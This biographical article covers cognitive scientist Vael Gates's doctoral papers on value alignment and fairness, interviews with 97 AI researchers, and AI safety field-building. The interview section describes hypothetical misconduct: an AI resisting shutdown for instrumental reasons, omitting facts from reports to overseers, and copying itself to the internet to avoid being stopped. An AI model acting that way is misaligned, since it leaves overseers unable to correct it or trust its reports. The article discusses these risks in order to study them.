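# Vael Gates: from cognitive science at Berkeley to AI safety field-building

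## Doctoral research at Berkeley on how people help and understand one another

Vael Gates trained as a cognitive scientist and works on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Gates focuses mainly on the large-scale harm that advanced systems could do. Much of AI safety concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Gates did some alignment research as a student, but since 2022 has mainly worked on field-building, which means bringing people into a field and supporting them there rather than doing its research. On a personal website, Gates says this work covers both the researchers and engineers who do technical work on AI safety and the people who work on its governance.

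Gates earned an undergraduate degree in neuroscience at Wellesley College, a master's at Cambridge, and a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. As a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, they interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. In February 2023, Gates published a website about those interviews and a retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub, a project they had founded. Their next project was Arkose, a nonprofit for machine learning researchers and engineers who wanted to move into AI safety. According to *Vael Gates*, a staff directory entry on The Org, Gates became Head of Content at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, in April 2024, and Arkose closed in June 2025. In January 2026, they founded Humans in Control, a grassroots group that campaigns for AI safeguards across US party lines. Jon Warnow, a veteran climate organizer,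 succeeded them as its executive director on August 10 (Humans in Control, 2026).

Gates's PhD was in neuroscience, with a specialty in computational cognitive science, which studies the mind by building mathematical models of it and testing their predictions on people. Their adviser was Tom Griffiths, according to two short biographies, Stanford HAI's *Vael Gates* (2021) and Stanford FSI's *Vael Gates*. Griffiths moved from Berkeley to Princeton in 2018, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, so Gates belonged to a laboratory that spanned both universities. Gates also collaborated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which supported the first of the three papers below and announced the second in *Vael Gates and Professors Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths Publish*. Dragan, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on robots, co-wrote both.

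Gates's dissertation, *Formalizing and Testing Computational Cognitive Models of Social Collaboration*, assumes that people collaborate using calculations they cannot observe in themselves, and that a working model of those calculations would help both people and machines. In the first of its three parts, Gates recruited thousands of participants to test an existing simulation of how large groups recall information together. The other two parts cover how to share a resource among people who want different things and how to infer what someone prefers, the subjects of the 2020 and 2021 papers below. While Gates was running Arkose, their website called the doctoral work "unrelated to my current work", though the earliest of the three papers is directly about alignment.

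### Teaching a robot the goal

Suppose a person is cooking with a robot and has not told it which dish they have in mind, so the robot has to work out the goal from what the person does. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) treat this as a small case of value alignment, the problem of ensuring that the objectives of intelligent systems match those of their users.

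Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the usual technique for inferring a person's goal from their behavior, assumes that the person acts like an expert working alone. But a person who knows a helper is watching has a reason to choose actions that reveal the goal. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework that Hadfield-Menell and others at Berkeley published in 2016, models this as a two-player game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it.

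Solving such a game can lead to an infinite regress, since the person must consider what the robot believes, the robot must consider what the person thinks it believes, and so on. The 2016 work avoided this by assuming two perfectly rational players who could agree on their strategies beforehand. Fisac and colleagues wanted a solution that suited real people, and borrowed one from research on teaching. A good teacher picks examples with the learner's beliefs in mind (the "pedagogic" part of the title), and a good learner interprets the examples as deliberately chosen (the "pragmatic" part).

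The model has four linked steps. Q is the best result the team can expect from a pair of actions, given the true goal, the state of the kitchen and the robot's current belief about the goal.

1. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). The number β measures rationality: near zero the person acts at random, and as β grows they settle on the best action.
2. The robot uses those probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule. Its new confidence in a goal is proportional to its old confidence multiplied by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted as the person did.
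3. The robot then takes the action with the highest expected Q, averaged over the goals it still considers possible.
4. Q itself equals the immediate reward plus the discounted Q of the next step, at which the robot will hold its updated belief.

Q depends on how the robot interprets actions, which in turn depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from its end, finding at each step a Q and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. The model doesn't reward the person for the act of teaching. They teach because they want dinner, and a robot that knows the recipe is more help in making it.

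The test case was ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach and tomatoes with toasted bread. Only the robot can purée or toast. In the simplest example, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. The person waits on the second turn. A robot using ordinary IRL learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. Given the same actions, the pragmatic robot infers that the person wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach.

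Fisac and colleagues then computed the chance of cooking the right dish out of four, for people of varying rationality:

| Model of the person | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly rational (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A fairly rational person with a pragmatic robot thus does better than a perfectly rational person with an ordinary one. However, the person in these figures is simulated and behaves exactly as the robot's model assumes. The 97% therefore measures how much there is to gain if real people teach this way, not how often they do. The benefit also nearly vanishes when the simulated person is erratic.

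Fisac and colleagues point out two further difficulties. First, a game may have several equally good solutions. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the red object" just as consistently as "fetch the blue one", so the robot needs some account of why people favor the natural convention. Second, the computation is still intractable in general for large problems. The paper won the Blue Sky Paper Award at the 2017 International Symposium on Robotics Research.

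In July 2026 the paper's first author returned to the question of how much computation the problem requires, working with a colleague at Princeton. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of tasks in which the person can make the goal clear in a single time step, after which the rest of the game is easy to solve. Their method replaces the endless regress with a short chain of imagined partners: a person who acts as if alone, a robot that expects such a person, a second person who anticipates that robot, and a second robot that anticipates the second person. They prove that the chain can stop there for this class of tasks.

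They also prove a limit on ordinary goal inference. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape the person wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. The person puts it at the side. If the robot's earlier confidence in the right shape was b, its confidence after seeing this can be at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes the person to be. Confidence of 20%, for example, can rise only to 33%. If b is below one third, the robot still thinks the wrong shape is more likely, and the person has no move that will stop it from building that shape. A pragmatic robot doesn't have this limit. It reasons that someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side suggests the shape the person wants.

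Other alignment researchers had criticized pragmatic robots because they may go wrong if the user isn't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, whether or not the user is teaching, a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what the user does, which gives the user more control. They call this being "corrigible", or open to correction. The reply is somewhat convincing when the alternative is a robot that nobody can correct. But a robot that responds strongly to a signal will also respond to one the user never meant to send, and their supporting example is a toy task with few possible actions.

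### Choosing one thing for two people

A robot that has learned what one person wants may still have to serve a family. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* opens with several such problems, among them a household robot that must cook one meal for a vegan parent and a child who will eat only orange food. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked what people think a decision-maker with no stake of its own should do in this position. They compared four rules, each of which assumes that one can put a number, a utility, on how much each person would enjoy each option:

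- **Maximax** picks the option with the highest utility for any one person.
- **Maxsum** picks the option with the highest total.
- **Maximin** picks the option that leaves the worse-off person as well off as possible.
- **Inequality aversion** picks the option that brings people's utilities closest together.

The paper's example has a hotel manager who can serve only one of four drinks to two guests. Each rule selects a different one.

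| Drink | The guests' utilities | Total | Lower | Higher | Gap | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Inequality aversion |
| Second | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 3 | Maximin |
| Third | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 7 | Maxsum |
| Fourth | 2 and 12 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 10 | Maximax |

Inequality aversion leads to the choice of a drink that both guests like less than the second one, which is the standard objection to it. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed over maximin and maxsum. John Rawls argued for attending to the worst-off, and John Harsanyi responded by defending a form of utilitarianism.

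In the first experiment, 173 people recruited on the online labor market Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw 20 tables of this kind, chose a drink for each table and explained their choice. The same drink is often best under several rules, so Gates and colleagues designed some of the tables to distinguish between the rules. In four tables every drink had the same total, and in another four every drink left the worse-off guest with the same utility. They then fitted a model that gives each rule a weight, with the weights adding up to one. In the model, people are more likely to choose a drink the higher it scores on the weighted combination of rules. This is again inverse reinforcement learning, applied to principles of fairness instead of a recipe.

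Maximin was the best description of 83% of participants when they imagined themselves as the manager, 63% when a robot served the drinks, 83% when the robot's guests were friends and 71% when the guests were strangers. Gates and colleagues found no significant difference between these versions and concluded that people want much the same from a robot as from a human. With about 35 participants in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The weights also predicted choices that had not been used to fit them. In the basic version, weights fitted to half the participants on half the tables predicted the right drink for the other half 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

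The results differed in one version, where participants learned that they were one of the two guests, but not which one. Rawls had proposed this kind of "veil of ignorance" as a way to obtain impartial judgments, and he expected people behind it to protect the worst-off. Participants in this version did so less than those in the others. Maximin still described more of them than any other rule, but only 48%, and maxsum and maximax both gained. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to everybody in this version, maximin received 0.52 and maxsum 0.48. The written explanations suggest that this was because people behind the veil tended to treat the choice as a gamble, with remarks such as "one of us might as well be very happy", while people in the other versions talked about what was fair or balanced. The gamble may have been easier to take because no real drink or payment depended on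 the outcome.

In the second experiment, the manager served the same guests twice (24 participants) or three times (21 participants). People seemed to keep a running total of each guest's utility and favor whoever was behind. Their individual choices followed maximin only loosely, but when the researchers added up each guest's utilities over all the rounds, maximin best described 87% of participants with two drinks and 71% with three. Participants did not generally take turns pleasing each guest by applying maximax every round, or simply repeat the fairest single drink.

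A third experiment tested that reading by giving 60 participants the sums already worked out. Each table now showed six options, each a total from two or three drinks in the previous experiment. Maximin best described 90% of participants for the two-drink totals and 83% for the three-drink totals. The looser pattern in the second experiment therefore probably came from the effort of adding up rather than from a different idea of what is right.

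It is unclear how far this result applies beyond the hotel scenario. Every option gave both guests something positive, neither guest was needier or more deserving, and there were never more than two guests. Earlier studies with similar tasks had mixed results. Engelmann and Strobel found in 2004 that participants often chose the option with the largest total, but Fehr and colleagues replied two years later that this was much less true of people who had not studied economics. Gates and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments with economics undergraduates. They also say it is not clear that a decision-maker should automatically copy what people intuitively choose, which matters for anyone who wants to build the result into a machine.

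### Inferring what someone prefers from how long they hesitate

The hotel guests had told the manager exactly how much they liked each drink, but people rarely do that. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) studied one of the clues that others use instead, which is how long a person takes to choose. If a friend instantly chooses a movie over a hike but takes a long time to choose a movie over a museum, most people would conclude that she likes museums better than hiking, even though she chose the movie both times.

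The paper explains this inference with the drift diffusion model, a standard account in psychology of how people decide between two options. It assumes that the mind collects a stream of noisy evidence about which option is better. The running total, x, starts at zero and changes according to

dx = μ dt + σ dW,

where μ is the drift, the average speed and direction in which the evidence moves, and σ dW is random noise. When x reaches an upper threshold, θ, the person chooses option *a*; when it reaches the lower one, −θ, they choose *b*. The time this takes is the response time. The drift depends on how much more the person values one option than the other: μ = β(u_a − u_b), where u_a and u_b are the two utilities and β is the person's sensitivity to the difference. (This β is not the rationality parameter of the 2017 paper.) A strong preference means a steep drift and a quick decision. A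 high threshold means a careful person, who decides more slowly and makes fewer mistakes.

An observer sees the choice and the time and wants to infer the utilities, so Gates and colleagues run the model backwards with Bayes' rule. The probability of a pair of utilities, given that the person chose *a* after time *t*, is proportional to their prior probability multiplied by the probability that the drift diffusion model would produce that choice at that time. Earlier researchers had inverted the model to estimate people's preferences. Gates and colleagues proposed that ordinary people make inferences consistent with the same calculation when they watch each other choose.

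In the first experiment, participants watched videos of a person choosing between two covered bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They then used a slider from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference) to rate how strongly they thought the person preferred the chosen item. Participants inferred weaker preferences from slower choices, with each additional second lowering the rating by about 2.9 points among the 415 people in the analysis. About one in ten always gave the maximum rating, however long the person took.

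The second experiment, with 478 participants, tested the movie, hike and museum inference. The person in the videos decided between A and B in 3 seconds and between A and C in 9, and participants predicted whether that person would choose B or C. If the person had picked A both times, the choices alone don't show which of B and C they prefer, but B is probably the less attractive because it lost faster. Participants leaned the right way by 8 points from the midpoint of a 100-point scale. When B and C had both beaten A, they leaned by 14.5 points toward the one that had won faster. In control trials, where the choices alone settled the answer, the figures were 25 and 22. The model had predicted the overall pattern but no gap between 8 and 14.5, so people evidently find it easier to compare two winners than two losers, for a reason the model leaves out.

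The third experiment (481 participants) tested whether observers allow for the other person's state of mind. A quick choice should be strong evidence of preference if the person is cautious, but might mean very little if they are careless. The model represents this as a difference in the threshold θ. It predicts that observers will infer stronger preferences from faster choices and from careful people, and that timing will matter more when the person is careful. The experiment confirmed the first two predictions, but the third effect was not statistically significant, partly because the actor in the videos looked attentive even when the text described someone careless and distracted. The researchers' preregistered rule would have excluded 44% of participants for failing questions about that text. They kept everyone in and reported that the stricter analysis gave similar results.

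They then ran two more versions of the experiment with new materials and about 480 people in each. In one, participants watched an exchange of text messages, with a moving ellipsis to mark hesitation. In the other, they read short written scenes. Both versions confirmed the two main effects. The text messages also produced the predicted interaction, but only weakly (p = 0.038), and most participants in that version failed the check on whether the person was careful or careless. Participants understood the written scenes much better, but there the interaction did not appear (p = 0.48). People seem to take both hesitation and carefulness into account, but there is little evidence that they combine the two in the way the model requires.

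## Interviews with AI researchers at Stanford and the turn to field-building

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) jointly hosted Gates's postdoctoral fellowship. In June 2021, Gates initially planned an ethnography of AI researchers. According to a Stanford HAI profile from that time, Gates wanted to learn how researchers understood the risks of AI, which technical directions they were pursuing and what the social world of the field was like, but had not yet settled the scope. Gates ended up doing a narrower study, interviewing 97 machine learning researchers over Zoom in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each.

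### How the interviews worked

Gates chose 92 of the 97 at random from researchers with papers at the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes these five as generally more senior people whose opinions about safety seemed particularly useful to hear. The main study, overseen by a university ethics board, covered 86 of the randomly chosen researchers. Gates interviewed the remaining six and the five recommended people in a separate project outside the university. Those 11 agreed in advance that Gates could publish their transcripts without their names.

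Gates recruited people by cold email and paid them. The email described a study of how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and the future of their field. It didn't mention AI safety, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. Gates later wrote on LessWrong, an online forum, that usually fewer than 5% replied, and that those who did tended to be sociable, have time, and want to help or want the money. So although the names were drawn at random, the sample consists of people willing to talk to a stranger for an hour. It was also 90% male, and PhD students were the largest group.

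The interviews began gently. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), one of the published transcripts, Gates first asks what area of AI the person works on (computational neuroscience), and then what excites and worries them most about AI. Gates usually went on to ask what the world would look like in 50 years, which most participants had never thought about. Three main questions followed:

1. When, if ever, will there be artificial general intelligence (AGI)? Gates used the term loosely, for a system capable enough to do a chief executive's job.
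2. Is it true, and dangerous, that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers meant them to?
3. Is it true, and dangerous, that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them?

The second question is about the alignment problem. Gates illustrated it with an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Wishes like these are hard to translate into a mathematical objective that a system can optimize. For the third question, the same AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. Nobody has given it a wish to survive, but it can't earn a profit while it is off. If it needs human approval and its overseers want a one-page memo, it can leave things out. Gates called the incentive to stay on instrumental, because staying on is a means to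 whatever goal the system has.

If time allowed, Gates also asked about policy, colleagues' opinions and whether the researcher would consider working on alignment. The interviews were conversational, and Gates argued back. Gates (2022) gives several examples in the transcript of a talk at Stanford. When some researchers said that people could always physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that a system with human-level reasoning might foresee this and copy itself to the internet first. Others pointed out that humans aren't aligned with one another either. Gates answered that most humans have little power, and that humans share a biology and much of a culture, which an AI might not. The results therefore include opinions that researchers formed while Gates was arguing with them.

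### What the researchers thought in early 2022

Maheen Shermohammed did the quantitative analysis and Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang tagged the transcripts, according to the announcement of the project's website, *"AI Risk Discussions" website* (2023). The AI Safety Field Building Hub paid for the work.

| Question | People with an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will there ever be AGI? | 96 | 73 said yes at some point |
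| Is the alignment argument valid? | 95 | 55 said yes at some point |
| Is the instrumental incentives argument valid? | 91 | 55 said yes at some point |
| Had they heard of AI safety? | 96 | 76% had |
| Had they heard of AI alignment? | 96 | 41% had |
| Would they work on alignment? | 55 | 13 were potentially interested, and 3 already did |

Of the 73 who expected AGI, 32% thought it would arrive within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer, so the figures add up to more than 100%. The most common reason people gave for thinking AGI would never happen was that they couldn't see it coming from current progress. In the talk, Gates also recalled people who thought that human biology or creativity was special, or that an AI would need a body.

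The table counts anyone who called an argument valid "at some point" as accepting it, even if they had also rejected it. At least 18 people did both with the alignment argument. This rule may therefore make the researchers look more sympathetic than a count of their final opinions would. It may also explain a discrepancy with the talk, in which Gates said that participants had been much less willing to accept the instrumental incentives argument than the alignment one. In the final count, participants accepted the two at about the same rate.

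*Interviews*, the project's summary page, lists the main objections. Many researchers expected people to solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, or to catch problems by testing systems before releasing them. Some said that perfect alignment was unnecessary. The usual replies to the instrumental incentives argument were that nobody would design an objective that created such incentives and that humans or other AI systems would supervise the AI. Seventeen people thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought that other large-scale risks were worse. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and Gates thought this had influenced the second group.

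The answers about working on alignment need the most caution. Gates tended not to ask the question of people who had rejected the arguments or didn't believe in AGI, because it would have frustrated them. The 13 interested researchers therefore came from a group skewed toward people open to the arguments. Almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The tagging was also fairly rough. Huang, who knew what the study was about, did most of it, and Gates did not check all of the tags.

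Gates spent more than 40 hours comparing the variables to see whether they could predict which researchers would be receptive. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2023), Gates reports that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. The correlation with the university's rank was −0.37 (p = 0.002), which is negative because the best university has rank 1. Gates did not correct for having looked at dozens of graphs and correlations. The result would remain significant after a standard correction for about 25 comparisons, but not for many more. The differences between subfields were so erratic that Gates advised readers not to trust them. Gates also concluded, more practically, that researchers who consider alignment work want a concrete project close to what they already do, which general philosophical arguments don't give them.

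All of these views date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They also predate several models from that spring, including the language model PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2, which Gates saw as evidence that AGI might come sooner than expected. The 41% who had heard of alignment is almost certainly too low for researchers now. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, using statements he had built from the objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. Only 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem. The rest knew at least a little about it, which is a stricter test than Gates's. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, but the academics knew the problem just as well. Instrumental convergence, the more technical name for the idea in Gates's third question, was still obscure, and 63% had at most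 heard of it.

Interviews from 2025 suggest a larger shift, at least among people close to the subject. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. However, Field and colleagues had sought out people who worked on that subject or had thought hard about it, whereas Gates mostly interviewed people who had not, so the two studies can't show how much a typical researcher's views changed.

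### The follow-up after five to six months

On July 29, 2022, Gates emailed the 86 participants in the main study, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said yes when asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. Gates was surprised by how many replied and how many reported lasting effects.

A reply rate of 95% is good evidence that people didn't resent the conversation. It also means that the results don't depend on a few enthusiasts. But the two questions ask people to work out what caused a change in themselves, which is difficult. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, ran experiments on survey questions of this type, such as whether a piece of information makes someone more supportive of a policy. They found that people often report their current attitude rather than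 how it has changed. A researcher who was already worried about AI might say yes to Gates for that reason.

The data give this explanation mixed support. Among people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. For the instrumental incentives argument, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The first result is also hard to interpret because Gates did not ask in which direction beliefs had changed. Someone who came away with better reasons for dismissing the risk could truthfully report a lasting effect.

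There was also no comparison group. Between the interviews and the email, these researchers had seen the new models of April and May, and some would have thought more about advanced AI even if Gates had never contacted them. They were also replying under their own names to the person who had interviewed and paid them, which may have encouraged some to say yes out of politeness. Gates could have addressed most of this by randomly assigning half of the willing researchers to a later interview, and asking both halves about their beliefs and work before the later interviews began. Comparing the two halves' answers would have given an estimate of how much the interviews themselves changed the researchers' beliefs and work.

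The 12 reports of new actions are harder to attribute to politeness, because each person had to have done something. Gates did not ask what they had done, so the actions could range from reading an article to starting a research project. None of the 12 were among the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. With such small numbers this may be chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about using stated interest to predict what people will do.

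### The talk and the transcripts

Gates presented interim results on June 1, 2022, in an online talk titled "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (Stanford HAI, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates*, 2022). They spent the first 23 minutes arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and the rest on the interviews. They also asked the audience the three main questions. Audience members answered in the chat and agreed with the arguments more readily than the researchers had. Asked about their own worries, Gates said there was a very good possibility that people alive now would die early because of AGI. Gates added that the future could be very good if researchers solved the alignment problem, with longer lives and help against other threats such as pandemics.

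Gates had already published the 11 transcripts from the separate project in May. Gates had not intended to release the other 86, but asked permission in the July email, and 72 people agreed, bringing the total to 83 of 97. Two researchers, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, let Gates publish their interviews under their own names. The new transcripts appeared on the project's website in February 2023, alongside Lukas Trötzmüller's guided tour of common opinions, which included counterarguments to the objections. Gates hoped that people would forward the site to technical researchers, so it was a way to continue the persuasion as well as to report the study.

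The notes that Gates published with the first transcripts already read like advice to recruiters. Gates warned young effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, against assuming that researchers only needed to hear the right argument. Gates wrote that people with established careers have worked-out views of the world, and that changing those views takes a real dialogue in which the relationship matters as well as the reasoning. Gates doubted they would have time for more interviews and invited someone else to take over.

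### Where social scientists fit in AI safety

By then Gates had been trying for several years to work out what a social scientist who cared about AI risk should do. In 2021 they had offered to supervise students in this area. *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks* reports that about 30 people got in touch, many willing to work without pay or credit. Gates took on eight of them for two months. Many people were interested, but it was less clear where they could go next.

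On July 20, 2022, Gates published the essay *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, whose full title also lists governance, support roles and community building as alternatives. Gates called it "a bit of a hot take" and invited disagreement.

The essay starts from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), a well-known article with a broader message. Irving and Askell argued that if AI systems are to learn human values by asking people questions, researchers need to know how well people answer. They concentrated on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method depends on judges being persuaded more often by true arguments than by clever false ones. Researchers can study this before AI systems are good enough to debate, by having people play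 the debaters too. Irving and Askell wrote that such experiments need no background in machine learning, and they named experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, social psychology, neuroscience and law as relevant fields.

Gates thought that the title had given readers too much encouragement. In practice, Gates argued, the article described a job for a few people with PhDs in quantitative cognitive science who could program, had run many experiments on humans and could collaborate with machine learning researchers. Gates fitted that description almost exactly but still found very few employers, and guessed that zero to two such jobs came up each year. An applicant for one of them, at the AI company DeepMind, told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on human subjects. Gates's point about hiring is fair, but Irving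 and Askell had asked for a wide range of social scientists, and employers narrowed that range. Irving, who had moved to DeepMind, had also replied to Gates's 2021 appeal, saying that he was working with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology.

Among the alternatives, Gates considered technical research the best role for reducing the risk and thought social scientists with the right skills should go straight into it. A few with a mathematical bent could do theoretical work or forecasting, but Gates was skeptical of looking for such people among social scientists when one could recruit directly from mathematics.

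The next option was meta-research, which studies the field and the people in it through work such as surveys of AI researchers or Gates's own interviews. Gates found this work the most interesting because it was about understanding people. They estimated that 5 to 20 excellent researchers were already doing it and doubted that it had room for many more. If given 30 more top people, Gates would have preferred to put them elsewhere. People learn a great deal from the first surveys, but researchers tire of answering them, and a new one is useful mainly when somebody has a plan for the results.

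Gates thought governance and policy were more promising, and that policy could absorb more people than governance research. Operations work and coaching were also possibilities. For every role, Gates wanted people to have a theory of change, an account of how their work would reach its goal. Gates also told readers not to worry about wasting their training. Gates had spent four years studying neuroscience and five studying computational cognitive science, used little of that knowledge, and was confident that this was right for their own goals.

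Gates's favorite option was community building, which in this essay means much the same as field-building. They came across the idea after about five years of "wandering around." It suited them because they could work with people and make up their own role. They also thought it was more forgiving than research, where a strong contribution often takes exceptional talent. The danger was a pyramid scheme in which community builders recruit only more community builders, so Gates tried to track how many people they had brought into technical AI safety, and whether those people would have gone into it anyway.

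The objection that Gates liked best came from a reviewer called TJ, who said that the essay "conflates job security with true demand". The number of funded positions shows what employers will pay for now, but the field may need a hundred social scientists whom nobody has yet offered to hire. Gates accepted that the essay was about the near term. This is an important concession, because scarce jobs are a good reason for a graduate to look elsewhere this year but a poor guide to whether a funder should create more. If good people follow the advice and leave, fewer will remain to show what the research could achieve. One reader, who admitted to being no expert, guessed that the area could absorb more than 5,000 social scientists over 30 years. Gates's figure of zero to two is also a guess, but it is about the near term.

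Other readers objected to the claim that people who go into governance don't get to use their background. One said the field had open questions for economists, political scientists, historians and others. Gates asked for examples where such training would beat general ability. The reader cited a question from a current project, how the supply of research talent affects technological progress at top firms, and said an economist could answer it much faster. But the reader agreed that general skills probably mattered more, and became less keen on recommending PhDs. Another reader, with a background in law and computer science, had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government. This person wrote that sociologists on those teams had been "massively useful", and that people who combined such expertise with knowledge of AI were in short supply. The work was hard to find, though, because so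 much of it came through personal contacts.

That last reply most weakens Gates's estimates, since a search of advertised positions would miss jobs of this kind. It weakens the advice less, because a newcomer without contacts would miss those jobs too, and Gates had said that they succeeded only when they "made up my own job" to some degree. Eight days after posting the essay, Gates announced the AI Safety Field Building Hub.

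## The AI Safety Field Building Hub and Arkose

Gates started the Hub with money from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022), Gates pointed out that people who wanted to try field-building had to come up with a project, find collaborators and build a track record by themselves, while those who wanted to try AI safety research could apply to several programs that offered mentors, funding and project ideas.

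The Hub was meant to give field-builders the same kind of start. Gates planned to hire remote contractors, initially for two months, at about $30 to $40 an hour. They would work on Gates's projects or ones that other organizations had no time for. Some would eventually take full charge of a project, and Gates would help them raise money for it. The first list of projects included analyzing the interview transcripts, training other people to hold similar conversations, and helping the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, run workshops at the main machine learning conferences. Gates also hoped to help someone make a film about AI safety.

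Most of the projects were for working researchers, whom Gates thought other field-builders were neglecting in favor of students. Gates wanted to get more very talented people into alignment research, especially people with at least a PhD. But established researchers are less willing than college students to change careers, so Gates expected that the whole AI field would first have to take alignment more seriously. Safety research would then bring prestige and promotion, and people would give up less by moving into it.

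Gates also warned that bad outreach could do more harm with researchers than with students. They therefore planned to choose people carefully, especially for the one-on-one conversations, which they called the "highest-risk" project. For those they wanted friendly people who knew the field very well, were tactful about status and preferably had academic or industry credentials. Gates found a couple of promising candidates, but the training never really got going.

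### What researchers thought of the readings

The Hub's main new experiment was a survey that took about five hours to complete. Gates (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, describes a pilot run with Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher. They chose people at random from the authors of papers at the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and a third leading conference, ICLR. Participants went through eight introductions to AI safety, some of them recorded talks, and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Twenty-eight people finished, and on the three ratings combined they ranked the materials as follows:

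| Rank | Material | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | Second |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Sixth |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | First (with Russell) |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Seventh |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | First (with Bowman) |
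| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | Fifth |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Fourth |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Third |

Gates concluded that researchers preferred technical material aimed at people like them, usually written by machine learning researchers, to philosophical material. The bottom three were favorites among effective altruists, and Gates thought highly of them too, so the material that had persuaded recruiters was often unsuitable for the people they hoped to recruit.

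The ranking supports this only loosely. Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems on human feedback, came sixth, while Gates, a cognitive scientist, came second. Participants could see who had made each item, and some may have rated Gates's talk generously because Gates was running the survey. Everyone also went through the items in the same order, with the three least popular in a row in the middle. Some of their low scores could reflect tiredness, or irritation with Carlsmith's talk that carried over to the next two. The written comments are better evidence. Participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

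Small differences in rank mean very little. One reader calculated that the difference between the ratings of the two best-liked items, 5.7 and 5.4, could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Gates had considered a formal test of the whole ranking but could not work out how to handle three ratings per person for each item, and published only summary statistics and the raw data. Field later cited the preference for technical material as if it came from Gates's interviews with around 100 experts, which overstates the evidence for it.

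Readers of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* also questioned its purpose. One noted that the two least popular items were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. A gentler introduction might persuade more people but also lead them to work on problems that matter less for preventing a catastrophe. Another thought Gates was assuming that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work, when knowledgeable researchers might have good reasons to disagree. Gates referred this reader to the interviews and added that researchers and effective altruists have different goals. Gates argued that even if the risk is high, someone with a selfish outlook could rationally keep working on AI. That explains why a person might accept the arguments without acting on them, but it doesn't explain why so many experts reject them.

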